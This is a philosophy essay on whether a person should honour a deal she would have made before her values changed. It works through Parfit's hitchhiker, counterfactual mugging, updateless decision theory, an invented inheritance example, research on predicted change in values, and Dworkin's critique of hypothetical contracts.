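# Judging the Deal You Wish You Had Made After Your Values Have Changed

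## Deals nobody made, and the problem a change of values raises

A hypothetical deal is an agreement that nobody made but that the parties would have made under stated conditions. Philosophers in the social contract tradition use such deals to judge institutions, counting a rule as fair if people would have accepted it from a fair starting point. Families use them when they ask what an unconscious patient would have agreed to. In decision theory, the study of rational choice, some writers hold that a person should honour commitments she never made if she would have wanted to make them given the chance.

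To follow advice of this kind, a person has to think back to an earlier point in her life, and her values may have changed since then. For example, a believer may have lost his faith, or a donor who gave to museums for twenty years may now think that only malaria matters. For such people, "the deal I wish I had made" is ambiguous, because the earlier self who would have made the deal and the later self who wishes for it want different things. We therefore have to decide whose values determine which deal was worth making. If we use the later values, we also have to decide whether the earlier ones keep any claim on the outcome. And if the later self is glad of a deal, it is unclear how much that gladness proves.

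An agent's *values* are the things it cares about for their own sake, including principles. A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent's values rank higher. *Earlier self* and *later self* refer to the same human being or agent before and after a change of values, without implying that there are two persons. The *counterparty* is the other side of an actual or hypothetical deal.

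### The hitchhiker and the coin

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a man whose car breaks down at midnight in a desert. The only other driver around is a stranger. The man cannot pay on the spot, so he promises a large reward if the stranger will take him home. But he cannot lie convincingly, and he never does anything he believes will be worse for himself. Once he is home, paying the reward would be worse for him, so he knows he will break the promise. The stranger can see this, and the man spends the night in the desert. Parfit argues that the man cannot simply decide to keep his word, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. Someone disposed to keep promises even when doing so is worse for him would have got home.

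Decision theorists have since raised the stakes and made the driver a better judge of character. In the version in *Can you control the past?* (Carlsmith 2021), the hitchhiker will die unless he reaches the city. The driver is selfish and an extremely accurate predictor, and he offers the lift only if he predicts that the hitchhiker will withdraw 10,000 dollars on arrival and give it to him. Once they are in the city, the driver cannot force him to pay. *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, a reference entry on the case, sets the fare at 1,000 dollars and makes the driver Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for his work on facial expressions. The driver's predictions need not be perfect. For a hitchhiker who values his life at a million dollars, being someone who will pay is worth the 1,000-dollar fare if it raises his chance of rescue by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

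Followers of the two leading theories of choice die in this desert, because the driver foresees that they would refuse to pay once in the city and drives on without them. A causal decision theorist picks the act that will cause the best results. Once she is in the city, nothing she does can send her back to the desert, so she keeps her money. An evidential decision theorist picks the act she would be happiest to learn she had chosen. She already knows she is in the city, so paying would bring her no further good news, and she keeps her money too.

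Parfit himself did not conclude that paying is rational. On the self-interest theory he was examining, the man in the desert has every reason to make himself trustworthy, yet keeping a promise is still irrational whenever it leaves him worse off. Parfit thinks this combination is no objection to a theory, and he defends it with a story about a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, so threats no longer work on him and the robber can only flee. It was rational to take the drug, even though what the man does under its influence is irrational. Since it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it, anyone who moves from "I would have wanted to bind myself" to "I should now act as if I had" needs a further argument.

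The hitchhiker at least got his lift. Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, takes even that away. Omega, a predictor of perfect honesty, tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, and on tails Omega asks you for 100 dollars. Had it come up heads, Omega would have given you 10,000 dollars, but only if it predicted that you would hand over the 100 on tails. Paying now brings you nothing. Before the toss, though, a person certain to pay on tails could expect

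0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = 4,950 dollars,

and a person certain to refuse could expect zero. With some warning you might have signed a contract to forfeit 1,000 dollars to a third party if you refused, and then paying Omega would be the cheap option. Nesov rules this out, since you first hear of the game after the coin has landed. The game will not recur, either, and you may not console yourself with parallel worlds in which the coin fell the other way.

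One reader answered Nesov with an everyday version of the problem. A lottery sells tickets at 100 dollars for a prize of 10,000, and only two tickets remain, one of them the winner. You are away, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Should you give Bob his 100 dollars? Someone replied that of course you should, because the ticket was worth 5,000 dollars when he bought it. Others thought the comparison was loose, because repaying Bob is an investment in a friendship, whereas you will never see Omega again. It is also unclear whether Bob would have kept a winning ticket from a neighbour who would have refused to pay for a losing one. Both doubts are reasonable, and they apply whenever the other party is an ordinary person.

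### The rule, and the fixed values behind it

Many writers have concluded from these cases that you should do what you would have wanted to commit to. Carlsmith describes this as following the policy you would have wanted to commit to from a standpoint that "forgets" some of what you now know. Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, invites the reader to make one "great commitment", to do from now on whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. Schmied's hitchhiker wishes he could walk away from the cash machine, but he works out that in the desert he would have bound himself to pay, so he pays. Schmied also quotes a definition by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant in which the agent does "whatever your earlier self would have committed to do".

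Carlsmith argues for the rule by imagining that, in the desert, he could convince the driver only by strapping on a bomb that would blow off his arm in the city unless he paid. He would gladly do it, but simply paying would achieve the same thing without the bomb. The rule conflicts with a principle that William MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that when you are certain of each option's outcome, you should take the best one. The hitchhiker who pays in the city violates this principle, and so does anyone who hands Omega 100 dollars. Carlsmith suspects that much of the disagreement is over the word "rational", since both sides would like to be the kind of person who pays and would commit to paying if they could. That explanation fits the hitchhiker better than the mugging, where the person never had a chance to commit and must still decide whether to hand over the 100 dollars.

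Someone who follows the rule can also lose far more than 100 dollars. Schmied adapts a case of MacAskill's in which a follower of the rule knowingly picks a box with a live bomb in it and burns to death. Beforehand, committing to pick that box looked like a way to save a few hours of cleaning at a risk of one in a trillion trillion, because a near-infallible predictor would put no bomb in the box for anyone who had made that commitment. In Schmied's telling, the victim keeps to the plan out of loyalty to a past self.

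What you would have wanted to commit to also depends on what else you thought you might meet. Another of Nesov's readers imagined a rival predictor who gives 10,000 dollars to anyone who would have refused Omega, and to no one else. Let p be the chance of meeting the rival instead of Omega. A commitment to pay Omega is then worth 4,950 × (1 − p) and a commitment to refuse is worth 10,000 × p, so paying is the better plan only while p is below about a third. The rule therefore can't be applied until someone specifies the standpoint, meaning the values and the information from which to judge the deal.

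Updateless decision theory turns the rule into a procedure. A policy is a plan for each situation that might arise, and the theory holds that one should follow the policy that looked best before one learned which situation one is in. Wei Dai (2009) proposed it in *Towards a New Decision Theory* as a design for an AI's decision algorithm, five months after Nesov's post going by the dates in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*, though the name came later. The programmer gives the algorithm a list of ways the world might run and a utility function over them. An ordinary Bayesian reasoner who saw the coin land tails would set the probability of the heads world to zero, but Dai's algorithm doesn't update, so it still includes the heads world when it calculates expected utility. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a tidier version that chooses a whole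 policy at once. Before any input arrives, the agent computes the expected utility of every policy f, EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), where the sum runs over possible histories E of the world, M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent adopts f, and U(E) is the utility of E. It then follows the policy with the highest expected utility, whatever input arrives. In Nesov's game, "pay on tails" scores 4,950 and "refuse" scores 0, so the agent pays.

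The formula has only one U, which isn't tied to any particular time. In all these cases the agent learns something and the rule has her set part of it aside, but what she wants doesn't change. Carlsmith's wording is also about forgetting information. Critics of this approach mostly share the assumption that values stay fixed. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, doubts that rationality requires a person's choices to fit together over time, but grants that you mostly share values with your future self, and bases the case on the different evidence you have at different times. Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, is more explicit. He would not expect a person's successive acts to add up to the best overall plan if her preferences at different times conflict. She is then like the players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does what is best for themselves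 and both end up worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* deliberately leaves out people left without lasting large-scale concerns by some transformation, remarking that inconsistent choices may be inevitable for them.

Leaving out changes of values is a fair way to keep a subject manageable, but they do happen, and some are thorough. The philosopher L. A. Paul writes about personally transformative experiences. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014) explains that such an experience changes your utility function and need not teach you anything new. This is awkward for standard decision theory, which takes the utility function in a decision problem as given.

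A change of values is even more awkward for the rule about commitments. The 4,950 dollars in Nesov's game is an average over heads and tails, and it matters to the person on tails because she still wants what she would have received on heads. Suppose instead that the 10,000 dollars would have gone to a church she has since left. She can still calculate the average, and she would still once have wanted to commit. But it is much less obvious that either fact now gives her a reason to pay 100 dollars.

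### The inheritance case

The difficulty is easier to handle in a small example with an ordinary counterparty. Mara and Leo each have a claim to an inheritance of 100, and a fair coin will decide which of them gets all of it. Mara would spend the money on wilderness, Leo on music. Each values money for their own cause at its square root and money for the other's cause at zero. The square root represents diminishing returns. To Mara, 50 spent on wilderness is worth √50 ≈ 7.07, and 100 is worth only √100 = 10.

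With no agreement, each of them has an even chance of 10 or nothing, for an expected 5. If they had agreed beforehand to split the money equally between the two causes, whoever won, each would have had 7.07 for certain, a gain of 2.07. Any fixed split that left more than 25 for each cause would have been better for both than the gamble, since √25 = 5, and an equal split is the natural choice for two people in identical positions. But nobody proposed a split, and Mara won the coin toss.

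If Mara still loves wilderness, she is in much the same position as someone facing Omega on tails. Sending 50 to music takes her from 10 down to 7.07, and she will get nothing back. Under the rule, she sends the 50, because before the toss she would gladly have accepted that loss of 2.93 in exchange for gaining 7.07 if Leo won and shared. Unlike Omega, though, Leo made no prediction, and nothing he has done depended on whether Mara would share. The only substitute for a prediction is the assumption that he would have signed the same deal and kept to it, and many philosophers deny that an agreement nobody made can bind anyone.

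By the time Mara spends the money, her values have changed and she cares only about medicine. She values medical spending at its square root, as she once valued spending on wilderness. "The deal she wishes she had made" can then mean three different things.

On the *old-values reading*, it is the deal her earlier self would have wanted, given her values and information at the time, which is 50 for wilderness and 50 for music. On the *new-values reading*, Mara keeps today's values but uses only the information available before the toss. Not knowing how the coin will land, she compares the same 5 and 7.07, so she again wants a split, now with 50 for medicine and 50 for music. On the *hindsight reading*, she uses both today's values and today's information. She knows she won, so a deal could only have reduced medicine's share, and she wishes for no deal, which leaves the full 100 for medicine.

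| Reading | Values | Information | Spending | Worth to earlier Mara | Worth to later Mara | Worth to Leo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old-values | earlier | before the toss | 50 wilderness, 50 music | 7.07 | 0 | 7.07 |
| New-values | later | before the toss | 50 medicine, 50 music | 0 | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| Hindsight | later | after the toss | 100 medicine | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The hindsight reading is probably the most common in everyday talk. Someone who wishes she had sold her shares in March is using everything she has learned since. The rule excludes this reading, because the point of asking what you would have committed to is to ignore how the coin fell. Even if Mara had never stopped loving wilderness, with hindsight she would wish for no deal and keep the 100 for her forests. So in this example, Leo's half disappears because of what Mara has learned, not because her values changed.

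The rule as its defenders usually state it does not decide between the old-values and the new-values reading. Demski and Garrabrant's phrase "earlier self" suggests the old values, while Carlsmith's version, in which the agent forgets only information, suggests the new ones. Neither wording comes from a discussion of changed values, so it would be a mistake to rely on either. The new-values reading is odd because nobody ever occupied its standpoint. By the time Mara cared about medicine, she already knew how the coin had fallen. This alone is a weak objection. Carlsmith points out that there may be no actual time at which you knew the rules of Omega's game but not the result, so ordinary cases can also involve a standpoint that nobody held, and even in those cases it is disputed how far back to go.

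Mara has to work out what she owes Leo's cause and, separately, what happens to her own half. Music gets 50 on both the old-values and new-values readings. They differ only on whether the rest goes to wilderness or to medicine, and Leo has no stake in that because both causes are worth zero to him. He would have been equally willing to sign a contract that named wilderness or one that let Mara spend her half as she pleased. But if her earlier self had seen the change coming, she would have wanted the contract to name wilderness, since money for medicine was worth nothing to her.

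Mara could also reject Leo's claim and accept her earlier self's, in which case all 100 would go to wilderness. An argument that settles one claim may not settle the other. Leo is a second person who ran the same risk she did, and he can release her if he does not want the money for music. Her earlier self also ran that risk, on behalf of the forests, but Mara cannot go back and ask for a release.

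### When the new values want a different deal

The two readings agree about Leo's half only because Mara's utility from money for medicine has the same square-root form as her earlier utility from money for wilderness. Suppose instead that each unit of money treats as many patients as the one before, so her utility equals the amount medicine receives. Judged from before the toss, the equal split gives her a certain 50, and the coin toss gives her an even chance of 100, so its expected utility is also 50. She is therefore indifferent between them and no longer values the insurance the split provides.

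Mara might still have wanted a deal on better terms. A split of 60 for medicine and 40 for music would have been worth 60 to her, against 50 from the coin toss, and √40 = 6.32 to Leo, against his 5. But if she wanted only a particular hospital ward that cost exactly 100, no such terms would exist, because half the money would be useless to her. The coin toss gave her an even chance of getting the ward, and no agreement Leo would have been willing to sign could have improved that chance. With these values, she would not wish they had made a deal, even setting aside the fact that she won.

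A Mara who has turned against music is harder on Leo. Say that she now counts spending on music as a harm of weight k, so that her utility is √(money for medicine) − k × √(money for music). The equal split would have given her

√50 − k × √50 = 7.07 × (1 − k).

Without it she had an even chance of 10, if she won, and an even chance of −10k, if Leo did, which comes to

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10k = 5 × (1 − k).

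When k is below 1, she wishes for the split. At k = 0.5, the split is worth 3.54 to her and the coin 2.50. At k = 1, both are worth zero. Above 1, both are negative and the split is worse. At k = 2, the split is worth −7.07 and the coin −5. The split guarantees her some of what she loves together with some of what she hates, so she prefers the coin once the hatred weighs more. Here too, she could have preferred a lopsided bargain to the coin. At k = 2, a division of 70 for medicine and 30 for music is worth −2.59 to her and 5.48 to Leo, which is better than the coin for both.

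The choice between old and new values therefore now affects Leo as well as Mara. Her earlier self had nothing against music, and on the old-values reading Leo's cause gets 50 whatever the value of k. On the new-values reading, if k = 2, Mara does not wish for the equal split. Leo's cause then gets either the 30 that music would receive under the lopsided bargain or nothing, although Leo has done nothing since he lost the toss.

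## Telling a change of values from a change of belief

The story of Mara stipulated that her values had changed. In real life, a person notices only that she now wants her money to go somewhere else. Either she has come to care about different things, or she has learned something about how to serve what she cared about all along. If she has only learned something, her earlier self has much less reason to complain.

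### Fundamental and derived preferences

A preference ranks one thing above another. It is *derived* if it depends on another preference and a belief, and *fundamental* if it doesn't depend on any other preference. Someone choosing between two lottery tickets doesn't care which she gets until she hears that the left one has won. Her new preference for the left ticket is derived, because she has it only because she wants to be rich and believes that ticket will make her rich. Only fundamental preferences express an agent's values.

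Two people who believe that God commands good deeds can both want to obey God and do good, but for opposite reasons. One obeys God because he wants to do good, while the other does good because he wants to obey God. They behave alike until both stop believing in God. The first man keeps doing good. The second has lost his reason for good deeds and may look as if his values have collapsed, but he would still obey God if he believed God existed.

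Many apparent changes of principle are changes of belief. A councillor who campaigned for rent control to help poor tenants keep their homes may turn against it once she becomes convinced that it makes landlords stop renting out their properties. Her old allies may accuse her of abandoning her principles, but she still wants poor tenants to keep their homes. The donor who moved from museums to malaria may always have wanted to do as much good as he could, and only recently have learned how little a bed net costs.

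New information can change what a person values, not only what they believe. Suppose a sociable man learns from a letter that someone he loved has died, and he loses his taste for company. The news is no reason to think that company has become worse at giving him what he wanted from it, so it changed what he wants without justifying the change.

### Informing the earlier self

The natural test is whether the earlier self, fully informed, would accept the later judgement. In a variant of the inheritance case, Mara never loved wilderness for its own sake. She wanted people to be healthy, and she thought that money for protecting wild rivers prevented twice as much illness as money for clinics. She counts each unit of river money as one unit of health and each unit of clinic money as half a unit, and her utility is the square root of the total. After the toss she learns that the river projects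 prevent no illness. Fifty for wilderness, which she had thought worth √50 = 7.07, is worth nothing to her, while 50 for medicine is worth √25 = 5.

If the earlier Mara had been told about the rivers before the coin toss, she would have wanted an equal split with Leo, with her half going to medicine. The split would give her a certain 5. The coin would give her an even chance of 100 for medicine, worth √50 = 7.07, or nothing, for an expected value of 3.54. The later Mara also wishes for the split when she sets aside the result of the toss, so the old-values and new-values readings agree once the earlier and later Mara have the same information.

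A strict old-values reading uses only what the earlier self knew, so it would send 50 to useless river projects. But the earlier Mara would have welcomed a clause allowing her half to be redirected in response to new evidence, and Leo would have had no reason to refuse it, since he gets his 50 for music either way.

If Mara loved wilderness for itself, her earlier self could learn and believe everything her later self knows about hospitals and the patients they save, and still value money for medicine at zero. The remaining difference between the two is therefore one of values.

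The test needs two refinements. First, the fully informed earlier self must not know who won the toss, since an earlier Mara who knew that she would win would want no deal at all, whatever she thought of rivers. Second, the later self must have the facts too. If someone had lied to the later Mara about the river projects, an informed earlier self would reject her judgement, and the test would wrongly indicate a change of values. Their values differ only where they still disagree once both have the facts. In practice a person may have both learned something and come to care less about an old cause, in which case her informed earlier self would accept part of the change.

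### Cases that strain the test

Suppose a friend persuades Mara that she cannot consistently hold that every human life matters enormously and also spend everything on forests. She has learned no new fact about forests or people. If she held both commitments all along, her earlier self could have followed the same argument. That doesn't show that she has only worked out what she already believed, because she could have resolved the inconsistency by giving up either commitment. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, makes this point about people who wish they had different values, such as someone who enjoys reality television but would prefer to enjoy Handel. He can restore coherence by changing what he enjoys or by dropping the wish, and Pettigrew sees no principled reason to favour the wish. Similarly, the earlier Mara might have kept spending on forests and revised her view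 of human life. Where either response would have been reasonable, the test has no definite answer.

New experiences cause a different difficulty. Pettigrew notes that new parents often say holding their baby taught them how important family is. Perhaps it did, but they may not be able to put what they learned into words. If so, the only way to inform the earlier self fully would be to let her hold the baby, and that might change her values too. Her agreement with the later self would then prove little about whether beliefs or values had changed, because she would have gone through the same change.

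Habituation often passes the test. Pettigrew's brother hated broccoli and refused to learn to like it, because he would then eat it, and he hated it. The joke works because he would obviously have no complaint if he came to enjoy it. Pettigrew's blog post *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* contains a similar case, in which you can pay £100 to join a twenty-year waiting list for a water park, knowing that you will no longer like water parks by then. You should save your money. In another case from the post, you expect to drift from liberal to illiberal views on immigration, and you can choose now which policy will apply in twenty years. Pettigrew thinks you should choose the liberal policy, because you regard your future views as mistaken. An earlier self who knows about both drifts defers to her later self on the water park but not on immigration, so the test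 can separate a change in what pleases someone from a change in what she thinks right, even when both happen slowly and without reasoning.

Religious conversion is a hard case because the two selves dispute the facts. A man who has lost his faith thinks that his earlier self, if correctly informed, would have stopped giving to the church, but his earlier self thought that unbelievers were the ones who lacked information. Since the later self always applies the test, the test will tend to show that the earlier self was merely ignorant. He can reduce this bias by asking whether his earlier self would still have wanted the church to have the money if there were no God, and what he himself would want if there were one. If the two selves give the same answers on both suppositions, they share their values and disagree only about whether God exists.

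Manipulation can work through beliefs or through values. If a cult has won Mara over with lies, telling her earlier and later selves the truth ends their disagreement. If it has worn her down through exhaustion and fear until she cares only about its leader, her earlier self would reject the new devotion, and her later self might keep it even after hearing how it came about. The test then correctly indicates a change of values. It would give the same result if Mara had come to care about medicine while nursing her dying father, so it doesn't settle whether the new values should count.

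### Stable tastes underneath

Some economists would deny that Mara's values have changed, because they treat tastes as fixed. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. When behaviour changes, they look for a change in prices or incomes, understood broadly. One of their examples is the old observation that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it becomes. On their account, what he wants is musical appreciation, M, which he produces from listening time, t, and a stock of skill, S, that grows as he listens:

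utility = U(M, Z), with M = M(t, S),

where Z is everything else he enjoys. The function U never changes. As S grows, an hour of listening yields more appreciation, so appreciation costs him less time and he consumes more of it.

Heroin has the opposite effect. The user wants euphoria, but past use has reduced his capacity to produce it, so he needs more heroin to get the same euphoria. If he cuts back only a little on euphoria as it becomes more expensive, his heroin use rises while his euphoria falls.

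The account of music is persuasive and fits the test, since a novice who knew how much pleasure practice would bring could accept the experienced listener's judgement. The account of heroin is less persuasive, because a drug that acts on the brain could easily alter preferences directly. Stigler and Becker propose stable tastes as a research method, to be judged by its results, and concede that the thesis cannot be proved directly. With enough hidden commodities, one can fit a constant utility function to almost any behaviour. For example, one could describe Mara as having always wanted moral satisfaction, which she used to produce from forests. That description would be wrong if she had loved forests for themselves, because she would not then have let them burn in exchange for the same satisfaction from another source.

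Pettigrew examines a philosophical view related to this one, which he calls the Unchanging Utility Solution. Suppose that on Monday you have to order ice cream for Friday. Early in the week you like lemon sorbet best, but by Friday you always prefer dark chocolate. You should order the chocolate, and your values haven't changed, because you wanted the pleasure of the taste all along. The proposal treats every apparent change of values this way. It holds that a person always values getting whatever she endorses at the time, and that one evaluates a possible life by adding up how far each moment gives her what she endorses at that moment.

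Pettigrew accepts the unchanging-utility view for ice cream but rejects it as a general theory. Aneri, one of his characters, values conformity a little more than self-direction and is choosing between conservation work and the police. Police training would make her value conformity much more, and police work would suit those new values very slightly better than conservation suits her present ones. On the unchanging-utility view, she has to join the police, and even a tiny gain of this kind would justify any change of values, however large. Pettigrew objects that this pays too little attention to what she values now. He doubts that a person so willing to swap her values for ones she could satisfy better would really value anything. Another character, Chinara, longs to have written a novel but expects to stop caring once it is finished. She would never have what she wants at the time she wants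 it, so on this view she should not start, although it seems perfectly rational for her to write the book.

On this view, none of Mara's money goes to wilderness, because by the time she spends it she no longer endorses spending it that way. Her earlier self loses out only because the money arrived late. Telling someone who doubts that this is fair that Mara's underlying values never changed will not reassure them. Pettigrew's own solution takes a weighted average of the utilities of a person's past, present and future selves.

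### One correct set of values

One can also hold that there is a single correct set of values and that people's own values are their opinions about it. Pettigrew calls this the One True Utility Solution and cites the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood as defending something like it. The utility a person assigns to an outcome x is then an average over the hypotheses she takes seriously about its objective utility:

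U(x) = Σ P(OU) × OU(x),

where OU is a candidate for the correct utility function and P(OU) is her confidence in it. Effie, aged twenty, thinks an army career is equally likely to have an objective utility of 9 or of 1, so she values it at 5. By thirty she will be 90 per cent confident of one or the other, and will value the career at 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 or at 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. She considers the two equally likely, and their average is 5. Her present valuation already allows for what she expects to learn, so she needn't choose between her present self and her future ones.

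If this view were right, every change of values would be a change of belief, and two selves who knew everything, including what is truly valuable, could never disagree. But the later self would not always know better. Pettigrew mentions someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms and knows that he will soon be confident that he is floating in outer space, but has no reason to believe it now. Fernando, who can bind himself to give a tenth of his future pension to charity, expects that by retirement he will prefer to give the money to his children. If he regards that shift as irrational, he can likewise ignore it.

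Pettigrew allows that there may be some objective facts about value, and he thinks most people agree that the destruction of the world is worse than a scratched finger. But the view requires a single utility function that assigns a number to everything, so there must also be a fact about whether studying particle physics is better than playing in a band, and by how much. He finds that extremely implausible. This is a good objection to the view as a general theory, but it leaves room for a modest version. Someone who once defended slavery and now abhors it has plausibly discovered a fact about value, but it is much harder to believe that Mara has discovered exactly how much medicine outweighs wilderness.

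### Models of how preferences change

Several theorists accept that fundamental preferences change and have modeled the change formally. Sven Ove Hansson and Till Grüne-Yanoff use a logic of preferences that takes one new preference as given and adjusts the rest as little as possible. Suppose Mara ranks wilderness above medicine and medicine above music, and then comes to rank medicine above wilderness. The order medicine, wilderness, music reverses one of her old rankings. The order medicine, music, wilderness reverses two, so the model selects the first order. The theorist can also mark some preferences as loosened, so that the model changes them before others.

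Richard Bradley extends the Bayesian method for revising degrees of belief so that it also revises degrees of desire. In his model, a change in how desirable someone finds certain basic possibilities also changes how desirable they find everything that bears on those possibilities. Suppose Mara is considering a job with a charity that she thinks has an 80 per cent chance of funding hospitals and a 20 per cent chance of funding forests. If she values forests at 10 and hospitals at 0, the job is worth 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2 to her. If those values swap, it is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. She has learned nothing about the charity, so a derived preference can change without any change of belief.

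Neither model explains what causes the initial change. Franz Dietrich and Christian List trace it to the reasons that move a person at a given time. In their model, only some of an option's properties motivate her, and she has a fixed ranking of sets of properties. Mara's ranking might place saving lives above keeping land wild. As long as only wildness moves her, she prefers to fund forests, and once saving lives moves her too, she prefers hospitals. Because her ranking stays the same, this may not be a fundamental change at all, and the model can't describe someone whose ranking reverses. But it helps explain why moral arguments are so hard to classify, since a good argument often makes a person moved by something she already knew.

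A more recent model adds a threshold. Each preference comes with a degree of commitment, which is separate from its strength, and an experience overturns the preference only if it is intense enough to overcome that commitment. If two medical students watch a patient die and the experience has an intensity of 7, the one whose commitment to medicine is 6 switches to physics and the one whose commitment is 8 stays. Testing this will be difficult because researchers would need to measure the intensity of an experience independently of whether it changed anyone's mind.

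### How far people see their changes coming

If Mara had foreseen her change of heart, she would have wanted the contract with Leo to name wilderness. Whether real people foresee such changes therefore matters when working out what an earlier self would have agreed to. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They asked some how much they had changed over the past ten years and others how much they would change over the next ten, then compared the predictions of people of a given age with the reports of people ten years older. In the study of values, 2,717 adults rated the importance of ten basic values, such as security and success. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older reported. The gap narrowed with age but remained among people over fifty.

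The same pattern appeared for personality and tastes, and Quoidbach and colleagues argue that it costs people money. One group of participants said they would pay 129 dollars on average to see their current favourite band in ten years, while another group would pay only 80 dollars to see their favourite band from ten years ago within the next week.

Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, complained that the researchers had relied on people's memories instead of measuring how much they really changed. The original paper partly checks this with a separate sample of 3,808 adults who took a personality test twice, about a decade apart. The correlation between their two results was 0.52. The equivalent figure was 0.51 for remembered change and 0.65 for predicted change, where a higher figure means less change. People seemed to remember past change accurately but underestimate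 future change, though this check covered personality and not values.

For statistical reasons, people can also appear to underestimate change when their predictions are sound. Suppose a man rates tradition at 5 and thinks he is equally likely to rate it at 4 or at 6 in ten years. His best single guess is 5, which counts as a prediction of no change. If he is right about the odds, he will report a change of one point ten years later. The researchers partly addressed this problem by asking another 1,163 people how much they had changed "as a person" and how much they expected to change. The gap remained, but they did not ask the same questions about values.

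Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, measured the values and personality of 155 students over a year and 203 graduating students over four months. Participants underestimated how much they would change and, to a lesser extent, how much they had changed. Some of the measured change must be noise, since people don't answer such scales consistently from one week to the next, and the best-guess problem applies here too. But that problem can't explain why participants expected more improvement on average than took place, and most of those who declined had not expected to.

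Other results are mixed. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, found that most Americans in a long-running survey predicted their future satisfaction accurately or expected too much change. Busseri and Harris (2020) attributed the conflict with the original study to whether one counts the direction of a change or only its size. Satisfaction isn't a value, so their finding doesn't undermine the result about values. Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura found, according to The Psychologist, that Japanese and American participants differed in how prone they were to the illusion. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, found that Americans rated personality as changing less over a lifetime than almost anything else they were asked about. But data on 166,971 people showed it changing at least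 as much as things like income and self-esteem.

People probably do underestimate how much their values will change, though nobody has a good estimate of by how much over decades. The earlier Mara might well not have thought to name wilderness in the contract. If she had left it out, that would be weak evidence that she was content for her half to go to whatever she cared about later.

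## Whether an agreement nobody made can bind

Mara never agreed to split the inheritance between their causes, so Leo can only point out that she would have agreed before the coin toss. The best-known modern argument from this kind of hypothetical agreement is in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls imagines people choosing principles for their society in an "original position", where none of them knows their own talents, social position or convictions, and he counts the principles they would choose as just. In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin accepted for the sake of argument that people would choose Rawls's principles, but asked why that should matter to people who had chosen nothing.

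### What a real agreement adds

A real contract gives people a reason to comply beyond the reasons they had for signing. Someone may sign because he has miscalculated his own interests, and it can still be fair to hold him to the bargain because he made it. Nobody signs a hypothetical contract, so this extra reason is missing. Dworkin says of such a contract that "it is no contract at all". The considerations that would have led people to agree may still justify enforcing the terms, but they would do so even if nobody mentioned an agreement.

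Suppose two people are playing poker and discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to abandon the hand, but the other refuses because he knows he is going to win. The first might tell him that he would have agreed to abandon such hands if someone had raised the matter before the game. Dworkin thinks this is only a vivid way of saying that abandoning the hand is obviously fair. If the second player could show that it was not fair, the fact that he would have agreed would give him no reason to do it. If he would have agreed only because he was desperate to play, he could reply that he was lucky nobody asked, and again his hypothetical agreement would give him no reason to abandon the hand.

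Appealing to a person's interests does not show that a hypothetical agreement binds them either. Suppose you would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, but on Tuesday you discover that it is valuable. A court could not fairly make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Selling was in what Dworkin calls your *antecedent* interest, meaning it was the best choice given what you knew on Monday, but it was never in your *actual* interest.

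Splitting the inheritance with Leo was likewise in Mara's interest before the coin toss, but now that she has won, it would only leave her worse off. Leo therefore has to appeal to fairness rather than to a contract, and the fact that she would have agreed beforehand does not show that sharing is fair. Two friends who each buy a lottery ticket might both have preferred, if asked, to pool their winnings, yet few people think the winner owes the loser half. Leo's best argument is that he and Mara had equal claims to the inheritance and could have divided it, so a coin toss was a poor way to settle the matter. Mara can reply that a fair coin also treated them equally.

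Another of Dworkin's arguments counts against the instruction to forget how the coin landed. He is answering the defence of Rawls that ignorance stops people from rigging the principles in their own favour. If exploiting an advantage is unfair, Dworkin replies, we can reject principles that do so for that reason alone, and if it is not unfair, making people choose in ignorance of their advantages needs some other justification. Similarly, if it is unfair for Mara to profit from winning, Leo does not need a hypothetical deal, and if it is fair, he has not yet given her a reason to ignore the result.

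Defenders of the rule about commitments can resist part of this, though their replies show only that Mara might have a reason to share. Dworkin is asking what a court or a government may impose on someone, whereas the rule is advice to Mara about her own money. She might have a reason to share even if Leo has no right to demand it. The painting comparison is also imperfect. The buyer who turns up on Wednesday would hardly have paid 100 dollars if the painting had proved worthless, so Leo is in a better position than that buyer, provided he would have shared if he had won.

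### The unstable bridge

The philosopher David Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, thinks that what a person would have agreed to can matter in its own right. Suppose you are about to cross a bridge, not knowing that it is unstable. A stranger knows, but you share no language and there is no time to find an interpreter, so he holds you back by force. Although you are refusing, he seems to do nothing wrong, because you would have consented if you had known the bridge was unstable.

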